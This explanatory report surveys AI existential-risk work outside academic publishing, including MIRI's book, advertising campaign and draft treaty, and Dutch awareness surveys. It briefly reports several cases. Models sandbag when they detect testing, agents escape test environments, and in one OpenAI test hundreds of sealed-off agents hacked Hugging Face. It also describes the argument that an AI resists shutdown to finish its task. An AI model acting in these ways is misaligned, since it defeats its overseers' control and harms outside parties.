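# What AI existential-risk research consists of beyond academic papers and conferences

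## What counts as research on existential risk from AI

Research on existential risk from AI is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, how likely that is, and what people could do to prevent it. The field is about 25 years old. Its members publish some academic papers, but they also write scenarios for the coming years, run crisis role-plays for officials, test new models, brief lawmakers and pay for advertisements. Some of these activities are not research, but the organisations that do research often do them too.

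The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), whose *Existential Risks* sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk is existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". On his account, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could recover from it, but one that could never end might. Catastrophic risk is the wider term, for harm on a very large scale whether or not recovery is possible. Defining existential risk as extinction alone would be simpler, but it would be a poor definition. As Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe would be dying out early.

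Bostrom's list already included AI. His example was a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The story exaggerates a worry with two parts. Developers may fail to give a system the goals they intended, and a system far more capable than they are may then stop them from correcting the mistake, because it can't finish its task if it is switched off. Researchers call the second part loss of control. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that machines will have no intrinsic desire to preserve themselves.

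For a long time the two sides had little to examine except arguments, but that has changed somewhat. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe AI behaviour that undermines human control as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". For example, a model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. They treat such behaviour as an early warning of loss of control, which is much weaker than evidence that loss of control will happen.

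The best-known expression of the worry is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American charity. Its signatories call "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The sentence contains no argument or probability, but it shows what a well-informed group was willing to sign.

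### A definition of research

Statisticians have had to decide what research is in order to count what countries spend on it. Their reference is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, from the organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles the figures. It defines research and development as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to find new applications for knowledge that already exists. An activity has to meet five criteria, all of them:

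- novel: it aims at new findings;
- creative: it rests on original ideas, not on routine;
- uncertain in outcome: nobody can be sure at the start what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take;
- systematic: somebody has planned and budgeted it, and keeps records;
- transferable or reproducible: other researchers could use the results or obtain them again.

The five criteria do not include publication or peer review, in which independent experts examine a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. A company that keeps its findings secret is still doing research, as long as it records the process and results for its own researchers. The definition therefore gives no reason to dismiss work merely because it appeared on a website or was never published.

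It does rule out a lot on other grounds. The OECD often draws the line between two activities that look much alike from outside:

| Not research | Research |
|---|---|
| Testing a product against an existing standard | Devising a new or substantially better test |
| A regular survey with an established method | A survey that forms part of a specific research project |
| Policy advice, media relations, public relations | A study that gives decision-makers thorough knowledge of some phenomenon |
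| Vocational training | Possibly, a new method of training |
| Raising and distributing research grants | The research that the grantees do |

Running an existing set of tests on a new AI model does not count as research, even though the work is systematic, another team could reproduce it, and nobody knows the score in advance. It isn't creative, because the safety team is applying a method it already had. If the model has learned to recognise the old tests and the team has to invent a different kind, the invention is research. Both pieces of work could easily appear in the same report, under the same names.

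The manual is a tool for accounting, not a ranking of what is worth doing. A briefing that persuades a parliament to act may do more about a risk than a dozen papers, but it would not count as research.

### Research, communication, advocacy and field-building

Much of the work that falls outside the OECD's definition of research is communication, advocacy or field-building. Communication passes on what people already know or believe. Advocacy tries to persuade the public or officials to support a policy, and includes lobbying, which is aimed at specific legislation. Field-building means recruiting, training and equipping people and organisations to work on a problem. One way to distinguish these activities from research is by what counts as failure. A campaign fails if it changes nobody's mind, but a study can refute its own hypothesis and still succeed as research.

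The one-sentence 2023 statement was communication, and its publishers presented it that way. DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the preamble described the statement as a way to overcome the difficulty of voicing concern about the most severe risks. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Center for AI Safety said it hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can express in public without seeming eccentric. The statement is also close to advocacy, since it is about what governments should prioritise, but it proposes no policy. The Center lists research, field-building and advocacy together as its mission.

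Mixtures like this are normal, because one piece of work can serve several purposes and audiences. More than 100 people contributed to the Singapore report, for example, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, officials of state safety institutes, academics, and an employee of the campaign group ControlAI. Most of the text sets out open technical problems, and one part explains these for policymakers. The writers also hope to influence research funding, and they argue that AI developers need stronger incentives and accountability. Casper and Mindermann nonetheless describe the report as "not a policy document", which is a fair description of most of its pages.

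In mixed cases, the OECD divides the work into parts and asks what each part is mainly for. Readers would be sensible to do the same. An organisation that wants a particular law has a motive to prefer findings that support it, and a company that wants to sell a model has a motive to prefer reassuring ones. Such a motive doesn't make a finding false, but it is a reason to want someone else to check it.

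### Why so much of the work bypasses journals

Speed is the obvious reason to publish outside journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a charity, added that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they cannot be "standing around writing". Many prefer LessWrong, an online forum where comments arrive within hours. Commenting on a post there called *Publish or perish*, a user who had moved from neuroscience described waiting for peer review as "an insane slowdown".

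Some reasons for not publishing academic papers are less flattering. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that researchers outside universities tend to give him three: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are busy and nobody wants to write them.

The form research takes also depends on its audience. A legislator with a vote next month needs a briefing, and most of the public will never read a journal. Regulators do read papers, but they do not seem to insist that the papers people cite to them be peer-reviewed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the public comments that organisations and individuals submit on proposed AI rules. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. Of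 the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later passed peer review, and some of the rest may yet do so. The figures cover AI research of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to work on extinction.

Some of the work would also be hard to publish in a journal. The *Alignment Journal*, which began inviting papers in 2026, is specifically for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. The scope its editors announced in *The Alignment Journal* excludes benchmark papers, tests of models without a theoretical or conceptual advance, and essays on research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. The editors are also unlikely to review work on governance for now.

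The last reason research goes unpublished is fear of spreading dangerous information. Bostrom raised this concern with a case from biology, in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal. The work soon appeared in the open literature. In AI, the equivalent might be working instructions for removing a model's safeguards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure to give researchers options between full publication and silence. Outsiders can't tell caution from commercial secrecy, so it is hard to judge how often danger is the real reason a result goes unpublished. A former OpenAI employee described to the publication Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through drafts, mostly with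 appearances in mind. This is only one anonymous account, but it is consistent with the company's incentives.

### What is lost without peer review

The most direct loss is that errors can spread before anyone has looked for them. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI safety, and 36% of them exist only as preprints. One of these, AdvBench, has more than 2,600 citations. Online comments can do the reviewers' job, and sometimes do it better, but the founders of the *Alignment Journal* observe in their earlier post *An alignment journal* that a few popular pieces attract deep scrutiny while the rest often get no expert review at all. They propose paying reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper.

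Researchers in a closed circle can also convince one another of weak claims. Transformer, a publication whose main funder also pays for much of the field, cites researchers who compare current studies of scheming AI (systems that pursue hidden aims) with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They think concerned scientists who all know one another are prone to read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who ignore the mainstream venues keep rediscovering existing methods.

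Strangers give less weight to unreviewed work. Critics of the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, held its lack of peer review against it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) treats NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as the place where safety claims gain scientific legitimacy. Literature reviews may also miss unreviewed work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), for example, covers only peer-reviewed papers and acknowledges that this leaves out a significant part of the field, including preprints and forum posts.

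Still, people can easily overrate what peer review would add. Overworked computer science reviewers hand so much of the job to ChatGPT that ICML, another major conference, has publicly condemned the practice. Reviewers also don't normally repeat experiments. None of the ten alignment papers Navaie examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a small pilot in which one person classified the papers, and the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%, which would still be low for a field whose claims concern human survival.

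### Who does the work

The oldest organisation in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Oxford opened the Future of Humanity Institute under Bostrom in 2005 and closed it in 2024. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, by which time companies had also begun hiring safety researchers. In the early 2010s, DeepMind could offer them more resources than a university could, and OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) later built their own safety teams.

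Governments became involved late. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and Japan and South Korea also have institutes. Campaign groups such as PauseAI, also founded in 2023, mainly try to influence the public and politicians, and some of them distrust the companies on principle. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate campaigning had taught him not to let industry "set the narrative". Researchers inside the companies also do some advocacy, and have pressed their employers, with some success, to set aside computing power for alignment work.

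These bodies are closely connected. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, started the testing project there that became the independent charity METR, and later headed AI safety at the American government's institute. Many of the charities also depend on the same few donors. These connections let people share findings quickly, but they also mean that the person checking a company's model may be a former colleague of the people who built it.

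## A public campaign: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's book, advertisements and draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in the field, no longer expects research to solve the problem in time. Since 2023 its main aim has been an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. Its two best-known figures have written a bestseller, its governance researchers have drafted a treaty, and in November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign.

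### The turn away from research

In a fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) described technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. Its work changed direction several times in that period. Yudkowsky founded the institute, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It then spent several years mostly building communities of people interested in existential risk, moved on to theoretical work, and in 2017 began a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

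For a while, MIRI had nothing to put in its place. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy called "death with dignity", which Kraus (2025) describes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Its premise was that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, and Yudkowsky had been writing much the same in earnest for months.

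Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, explained MIRI's next steps in a 2024 strategy update. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about research. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was that AI of roughly human ability was nine years away. Meanwhile, the public and politicians were listening. A 2023 *TIME* article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking people for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI doomsday.

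MIRI therefore put policy first, used communications to support it, and gave research a lower priority. Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

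This argument compares options that are all unlikely to succeed, and people who shared MIRI's fears disputed it. One staff member dissented in the update itself, arguing that MIRI's comparative advantage was research and that technical arguments aimed at government scientists and company decision-makers were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. An outside critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical work. There was also rather little evidence in 2024 that the public was receptive. Page views and a senator's question show attention, but a treaty would require much more than that.

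MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment work, and its governance team writes papers. But MIRI writes on its "About" page that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Most of MIRI's public work in 2025 went into a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add that they are not exaggerating.

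A central idea of the book is that modern AI is "grown, not crafted". Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually find the line responsible for a fault. Developers of a large AI model instead run a training process that adjusts it until it performs well, and they don't fully understand the result. So they can't simply write in the goals they want. The conclusion that everyone dies also requires that the goals the AI ends up with be bad for people and that nobody manage to correct the system once it is running.

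MIRI has not always put the claim so strongly. In May 2026, introducing a post about its draft agreement, MIRI (2026) called catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of building superhuman AI with present methods. This wording allows for the possibility of survival, which the book's sentence rules out. The weaker claim would be enough to justify a treaty and is much easier to defend.

Certainty is nonetheless part of what MIRI offers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the reviewer recalls giving out grants for AI work and asking MIRI why it deserved money more than groups with Harvard graduates or Geoffrey Hinton on their side. MIRI's answer was "moral clarity". The reviewer describes most people in AI safety as uncertain and confused, and calls MIRI "a group of loosely-organized weird people".

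Endorsements from outsiders mattered for a group with that reputation, so the campaign began by collecting them. MIRI obtained quotations for the book from a retired three-star general, several former National Security Council directors, the geneticist George Church, Yoshua Bengio and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. People who agree on little else also endorsed it, including the actress Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The endorsers thought the book worth reading, but they didn't necessarily agree with the claim in its title.

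Interviews began before the book came out on 16 September 2025. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky said the tone might put some people off, but that someone "has to say what's actually happening". The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and the authors appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*, Sam Harris's podcast and many other programmes, which together drew millions of views. Newspapers reviewed the book widely, and MIRI concedes that reactions were often polarised. A large online supplement gave more detail, and the same website carried an annotated first draft of a treaty from launch day.

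All of this is easy to check, but the book's sales rank partly reflects how well organised MIRI's existing supporters were. In March 2026, while asking supporters to buy tickets for a documentary called *The AI Doc*, MIRI (2026) thanked them for their work on the book and said that without that work "we might never have gotten on" the list. Getting supporters to buy early is normal in publishing.

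The effect on politicians is harder to establish. MIRI reports that "various" members of Congress said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, but it doesn't name them or say what they now think. The one public act by a named member came in January 2026, when Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in the chambers of Congress, according to a post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) for the book's first anniversary. This shows only that he had noticed the book and wanted others to notice it.

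Other claims in the 2025 appeal are impressions, and MIRI mostly presents them that way. Its staff found their talks with policymakers "meaningfully more productive" than a year earlier and found friends and strangers more aware of the danger. They also thought that journalists now routinely mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence. Even if these impressions are right, the book may not be the cause, because AI was changing quickly. The anniversary post says that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, became part of ordinary programmers' work in 2025, and that some broke out of their test environments in 2026. People would probably have become more worried about AI in those years even if Yudkowsky and Soares had written nothing. MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact confidently.

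MIRI chose a strategy whose results are hard to measure. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* says that MIRI could not easily tell which of op-eds, podcasts and press interviews worked, so it would pursue all of them. A comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* defends the approach, saying that MIRI wants the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, "without exhaustive justification of each one". This defense has some merit, since a charity that funded only projects with provable effects would never have backed the book. But it leaves donors with little evidence for comparing a dollar spent on the campaign with a dollar spent elsewhere.

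MIRI has made some effort to better measure the effect of its messages. In late 2025 it wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments and formats were working, and by June 2026 it could cite a survey of an audience's views before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard. Other groups have run larger surveys of this kind, which can at least show whether a message changes minds in the short term.

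No separate figure for the book's cost is public. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in total in 2025, and had roughly seven people working full-time on communications, including the book's two authors. It says that producing and promoting the book cost far more than the book brought in. The publicity did not quickly lead to donations either. Its fundraising appeal had a target of $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million from donors, plus a matching grant of $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), an update from June, mentions further "generous donations" but does not give the amount.

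### The Do Not Accept campaign

After the book, MIRI planned to write less and spread its existing work. It promoted *The AI Doc*, a film made by others in which two of its staff appear, and which sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. It also started AI StopWatch, a news service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, hoping that readers drawn by the other topics will go on to read about extinction.

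The November 2026 campaign was for people who had done none of this reading. Its website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people click through without reading. AI companies are deciding everyone's future, the site tells visitors, and "here's what they've signed you up for". Five terms follow:

- the companies' AIs are already escaping their control;
- the companies don't understand how the AIs work;
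- they keep breaking their safety commitments;
- AI "will very likely kill everyone";
- the companies can't stop, because someone else might build it first.

At the end, visitors can add their name to a list of people who do not accept. There is also a short film. According to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that relays a trade-press report, MIRI made the campaign with the agency Don't Panic and intended to show the film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York. Bourgon said the purpose was to let people see what they were being signed up for and refuse. The website does not list the campaign's cost. A year earlier, MIRI had provisionally budgeted about $1.2 million for all its 2026 outreach programmes, excluding staff, though the later donations may have raised that.

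The post's author thinks the film will convince few people who don't already know the subject. Neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence, the author complains, and some viewers may confuse it with "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI in general. The film claims that superintelligence threatens everything we love but gives no reason to believe it. Viewers already think extinction would be bad, but they have to visit a website to learn how AI could cause it. As a comparison, the author asks whether anyone would visit "donotsupport.science" after an advertisement claiming that scientists were trying to kill them.

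MIRI did not reply, but two other forum users did. Caleb Biddulph argued that many people already distrust AI companies and know about murderous machines from *The Terminator*, and that the word "superintelligence" more or less explains itself. He added that plenty of people respond better when emotion comes before argument. The critic answered that emotion was fine but had to be attached to something, and that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots, which are very different from the Terminator. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because people in a society that advertises whatever it cares about take silence as a sign that hardly anyone is worried.

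The complaint about a missing argument is fair to the film but not to the website, which offers plenty of evidence, though its quality is uneven. The first term is the best supported. MIRI cites a Reuters report on an OpenAI test in which about 1,200 AI agents, meant to be sealed off from each other and from the internet, set up their own message board. Around 700 of them took part in hacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and ran their own code on the company's machines. For the second term, MIRI quotes a technical paper in which an engineer, obviously joking, attributed his results to "divine benevolence".

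The fourth term, that AI will very likely kill everyone, matters most and has the weakest support. Its listed sources are two open statements, an opinion poll and a United Nations report on the loss of species. One of the statements, the single sentence of 2023, gives no probability. The poll and signatures show that many people are worried, including some who know the technology well. A visitor who wants to know why they are worried would do better to read the book.

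Herd's point may still hold. A cinema advertisement has perhaps a minute, and it can succeed by making people a little more willing to listen next time. But the undefined word would be easy to explain in a phrase short enough for a poster, such as "AI that is better than people at everything".

### The draft agreement

The companies answer any call for restraint by saying that if they stop, someone less careful will build it, which is the fifth term on the website. MIRI accepts that one company or country stopping alone would not be enough, so it wants an international agreement. Its Technical Governance Team reached the same conclusion in a late-2025 paper that compared four ways governments might handle AI that is about to surpass people. The team found the risk of catastrophe unacceptably large in every option except a halt. That conclusion rests partly on judgement, because the team had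 to decide how likely each disaster was and how much risk to accept, and MIRI had already favoured a halt for two years.

On 18 November 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team released *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a fuller version of the treaty on the book's website. MIRI describes the agreement as an example meant to show that a halt is possible. Its two main provisions limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain kinds of AI research.

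The draft treaty limits training by setting thresholds in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. More operations generally produce a more capable model, so treaty-writers can use the count to set limits before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The measure is crude, and a badly chosen threshold could allow the training it is meant to stop or restrict harmless work. The team published a separate post on the same day explaining its choice of thresholds.

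A ceiling on training would not work for long without restrictions on research, because researchers keep finding ways to build more capable systems with the same number of operations. If they were free to continue, a training run just under the limit could eventually produce the system that the limit was meant to prevent. Scientists are likely to resent this provision most, because it would forbid people to investigate certain questions at all.

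Countries would sign such an agreement only if they could tell whether their rivals were cheating. MIRI's work on this centres on chips. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, so inspectors who knew where the chips were and what they were being used for would have a good chance of noticing a forbidden training run. Production of the most advanced chips depends on very few companies, including the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Banned research would be harder to detect, since a few people with a new idea may need little equipment until they test it at scale.

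Much of this was unfinished when the agreement came out. MIRI wrote a few weeks later that its team had mostly studied high-level questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the relevant computing, and was "only just beginning" to work out specifics. The team still wanted to find out, among other things, what engineers could do next to develop ways of verifying how a chip is used that its owner can't tamper with. It had six more papers accepted for a workshop on technical governance at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

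The treaty text is closer to policy advice than to research by the OECD's criteria, because it mostly puts an existing position into legal form. The verification work is a better candidate for research, because nobody knows at the start whether a tamper-proof method exists and other teams could build on the answer. The answer would also be useful to governments that wanted something much milder than a halt. AI 2040, a scenario that a later section describes, also includes a treaty.

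In late 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher of MIRI's governance team spoke about verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board. MIRI also asks the public to write to their representatives and to pledge to join a march in Washington, which will go ahead only if 100,000 others pledge too. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website, explains that the march would demand an international treaty banning superintelligence.

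MIRI's main evidence that rivals can agree is nuclear arms control. Its campaign site cites the joint statement of the American and Soviet leaders in 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These are examples of enemies accepting limits and inspections, but they are weaker precedents for a halt because the nuclear powers kept their weapons. Those powers gave up the least when they thought the advantage was greatest, and governments may well expect a similar advantage from superintelligence.

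There is little sign yet of the political will needed for a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders, who held a public forum on the existential threat from AI in April 2026, said that "there has been no serious discussion" of it in the Senate. A draft treaty could still be useful if that changed suddenly, for example after an accident, since politicians in a hurry tend to use whatever text is ready.

### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

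People often suspect that extinction warnings are a way to advertise AI. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still work as marketing: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." He was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone within the decade, and that this was no marketing stunt. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public at enormous valuations, and investors need to believe that the technology is immensely powerful.

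Serazio is writing about Coxon, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and others in Silicon Valley. The objection doesn't explain MIRI's motives well. The institute sells no AI, it lost money on the book, and the agreement it wants would ban the companies from building the product that investors are paying for. Anthropic, by contrast, said in June 2026 that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, which doesn't commit the company to anything in the meantime.

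MIRI's president, Soares, makes a version of the objection himself. He signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which was published in view of Anthropic's share offering and accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build the technology it warns about. MIRI does benefit from alarm, which attracts donations and readers. But it is a campaigning charity, and its supporters would have some reason to object if its work helped Anthropic's share price.

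However, Serazio's claim is also about effects. He calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", so good motives don't rebut it. MIRI argues that AI will be extraordinarily powerful and that nobody will be able to control it, but an investor could believe only the first claim. MIRI also provides a good deal of material supporting that claim. In the same update in which it called for a halt, it reported that an OpenAI model had solved a famous mathematical problem that people had failed to solve.

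The demand for a halt should have the opposite effect, because someone who expects governments to ban frontier development should pay less for a company that depends on it. Whether MIRI's warnings help or hurt the companies therefore probably depends on how seriously people take the proposed ban. It would be awkward for MIRI if it persuaded people that superintelligence is coming but not that anyone can stop it, since that could help the companies.

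Serazio offers no direct evidence that fear sells AI. He has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, with examples involving book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If companies thought the threat of extinction attracted customers, one might expect at least a few to mention it. Investors could still react differently, and commercials wouldn't reveal that.

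The objection weakens some of MIRI's evidence more than it weakens MIRI itself. The website Do Not Accept shows the names of the company heads who signed the 2023 statement, because it is usually persuasive when people building a product admit that it is dangerous. The admission is less persuasive if it also helps to sell the product. That problem doesn't affect Bengio's signature, which the site also displays, or the Hugging Face attack, which outside investigators examined.

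The newsletter letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* makes a different complaint, which applies more directly to groups like MIRI. It expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, while deeply disagreeing with them, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. MIRI plans to measure which arguments work, and this could lead to the same problem if it began choosing arguments for their effect, whether or not they were the real reasons for its view. So far MIRI has erred towards bluntness instead, since a group that tailored its message to focus groups would probably not have called its book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

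## Measuring public awareness: the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys

MIRI can't say how many people its book and advertisements have persuaded. The Existential Risk Observatory, a small Dutch charity that also campaigns on extinction risk, has tried to measure what the public knows. Since December 2022 it has asked groups of Americans what might cause human extinction, and in summer 2026, 34% mentioned AI. When another poll asked people directly whether AI's threat to human survival concerned them, more than twice that share said yes. Much of the gap comes from how pollsters asked the question.

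### Newspaper articles and debates

Otto Barten, a physicist and energy engineer, founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in May 2021. He and his colleagues thought that researchers seldom made time to explain existential risk to the public, and that wider awareness would bring the field more talent, money and institutions. In its founding announcement, the Observatory set a target of 25% more articles on the subject in major Dutch news outlets by the end of March 2022.

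Dutch national newspapers published seven pieces on AI and existential risk in 2021 without the Existential Risk Observatory's help. With help from academics and a freelance publicist, the charity placed two more, one in *De Telegraaf*, the country's largest newspaper, and one in *Het Parool*, which increased the total by 29%. It concluded that a small organisation could influence a national debate, but two op-eds are weak evidence for that. Counting articles measures the campaigners' output and doesn't show whether readers changed their minds.

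By November 2024, the charity had published four pieces in *TIME* and about 20 others in two years. The fourth *TIME* piece proposed a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", which the charity expanded into a 34-page paper in March 2025. Barten told potential donors that $35,000 would pay for roughly two articles in leading outlets and ten supporting ones, and that an event cost about $20,000. At the time, the charity had enough money for five months. MIRI, by comparison, has a budget of about $7 million.

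The Existential Risk Observatory spent much less on one of the debates, an event in Amsterdam that cost under €2,000 and required roughly four weeks of full-time work by two senior staff. Two Dutch members of parliament joined a panel after a remote talk by Stuart Russell, and the event filled a 320-seat hall. The organisers chose not to invite a sceptic because that might have made them less likely to achieve their goals, but several people in the audience would have preferred more of a debate. Both politicians asked for a follow-up meeting, which is a good return on €2,000, although the organisers admitted that AI was "just one of fifty issues" for the two politicians. The Dutch parliament passed a motion asking for more AI safety research, but it did so before the event.

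### The awareness series

The Observatory's main survey question asks people to list, from most to least probable, three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Researchers count a person as aware if the list includes AI or something similar. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" doesn't. The method's main merit is that the question doesn't mention AI, so people counted as aware have connected AI with extinction without a hint.

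The participants are adults who live in the United States and are fluent in English. The charity recruits them through Prolific, a website that finds people for online studies. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the sample size as 300 and reports five results. The last column below shows the sampling error that a random sample of that size would have.

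| Survey | Share who named AI | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 points |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5 points |

Sampling error is how far a result is likely to be off just because the researchers asked some people and not others. The usual margin, which covers 95% of random samples, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of people asked. If 34% of 300 people gave an answer, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66/300) = 0.054, or about five percentage points either way.

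The rise from 24% to 34% means that about 102 people named AI, up from 72. The margin of error on the difference is √(5.4² + 4.8²) ≈ 7.2 points, so the true rise was probably between 3 and 17 points. If awareness hadn't changed, a gap of ten points or more would appear in fewer than one in a hundred pairs of surveys, so the rise is unlikely to be chance if both surveys had 300 people. They may not have had exactly that number, since the April 2023 survey had 350.

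The Observatory also thinks awareness is rising faster than it did in the previous two years, though it calls this conclusion more speculative. Awareness rose nine points in the 20 months to December 2025 and then ten points in well under a year, but with margins of error this wide, the acceleration could be due to chance.

The calculation assumes a random sample, but Prolific's volunteers aren't a random sample. In a comment on the charity's earlier work, Peter Wildeford warned that they are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Pollsters normally correct for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. The Observatory doesn't mention doing so.

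A constant bias would distort only the level, but this one may also have distorted the trend. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. A sample with too many liberals would therefore have made little difference in 2023 but would have exaggerated the increase by 2026.

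There is also some doubt about what the answers mean. The charity concedes that some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously, and it doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. Someone who writes "AI" may be thinking of a superintelligence or of a government with AI weapons. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* pointed out that someone else may take AI seriously but rank it fourth, behind nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. Barten agreed but doubted that this mattered much, because few people have even three serious worries about extinction. He also said that asking for probabilities worked worse, since many people would give a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing any danger from AI.

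Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put almost the same question to 1,452 people in Britain in summer 2024 and weighted the answers to match the adult population. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with the Observatory's 15% for Americans a few months earlier. Because the surveys covered different countries, weighting may not explain the gap. The British survey also showed how the three blanks can affect the result. Voters for Reform, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI, and the researchers suspected this was partly because so few of them had used a blank for climate change.

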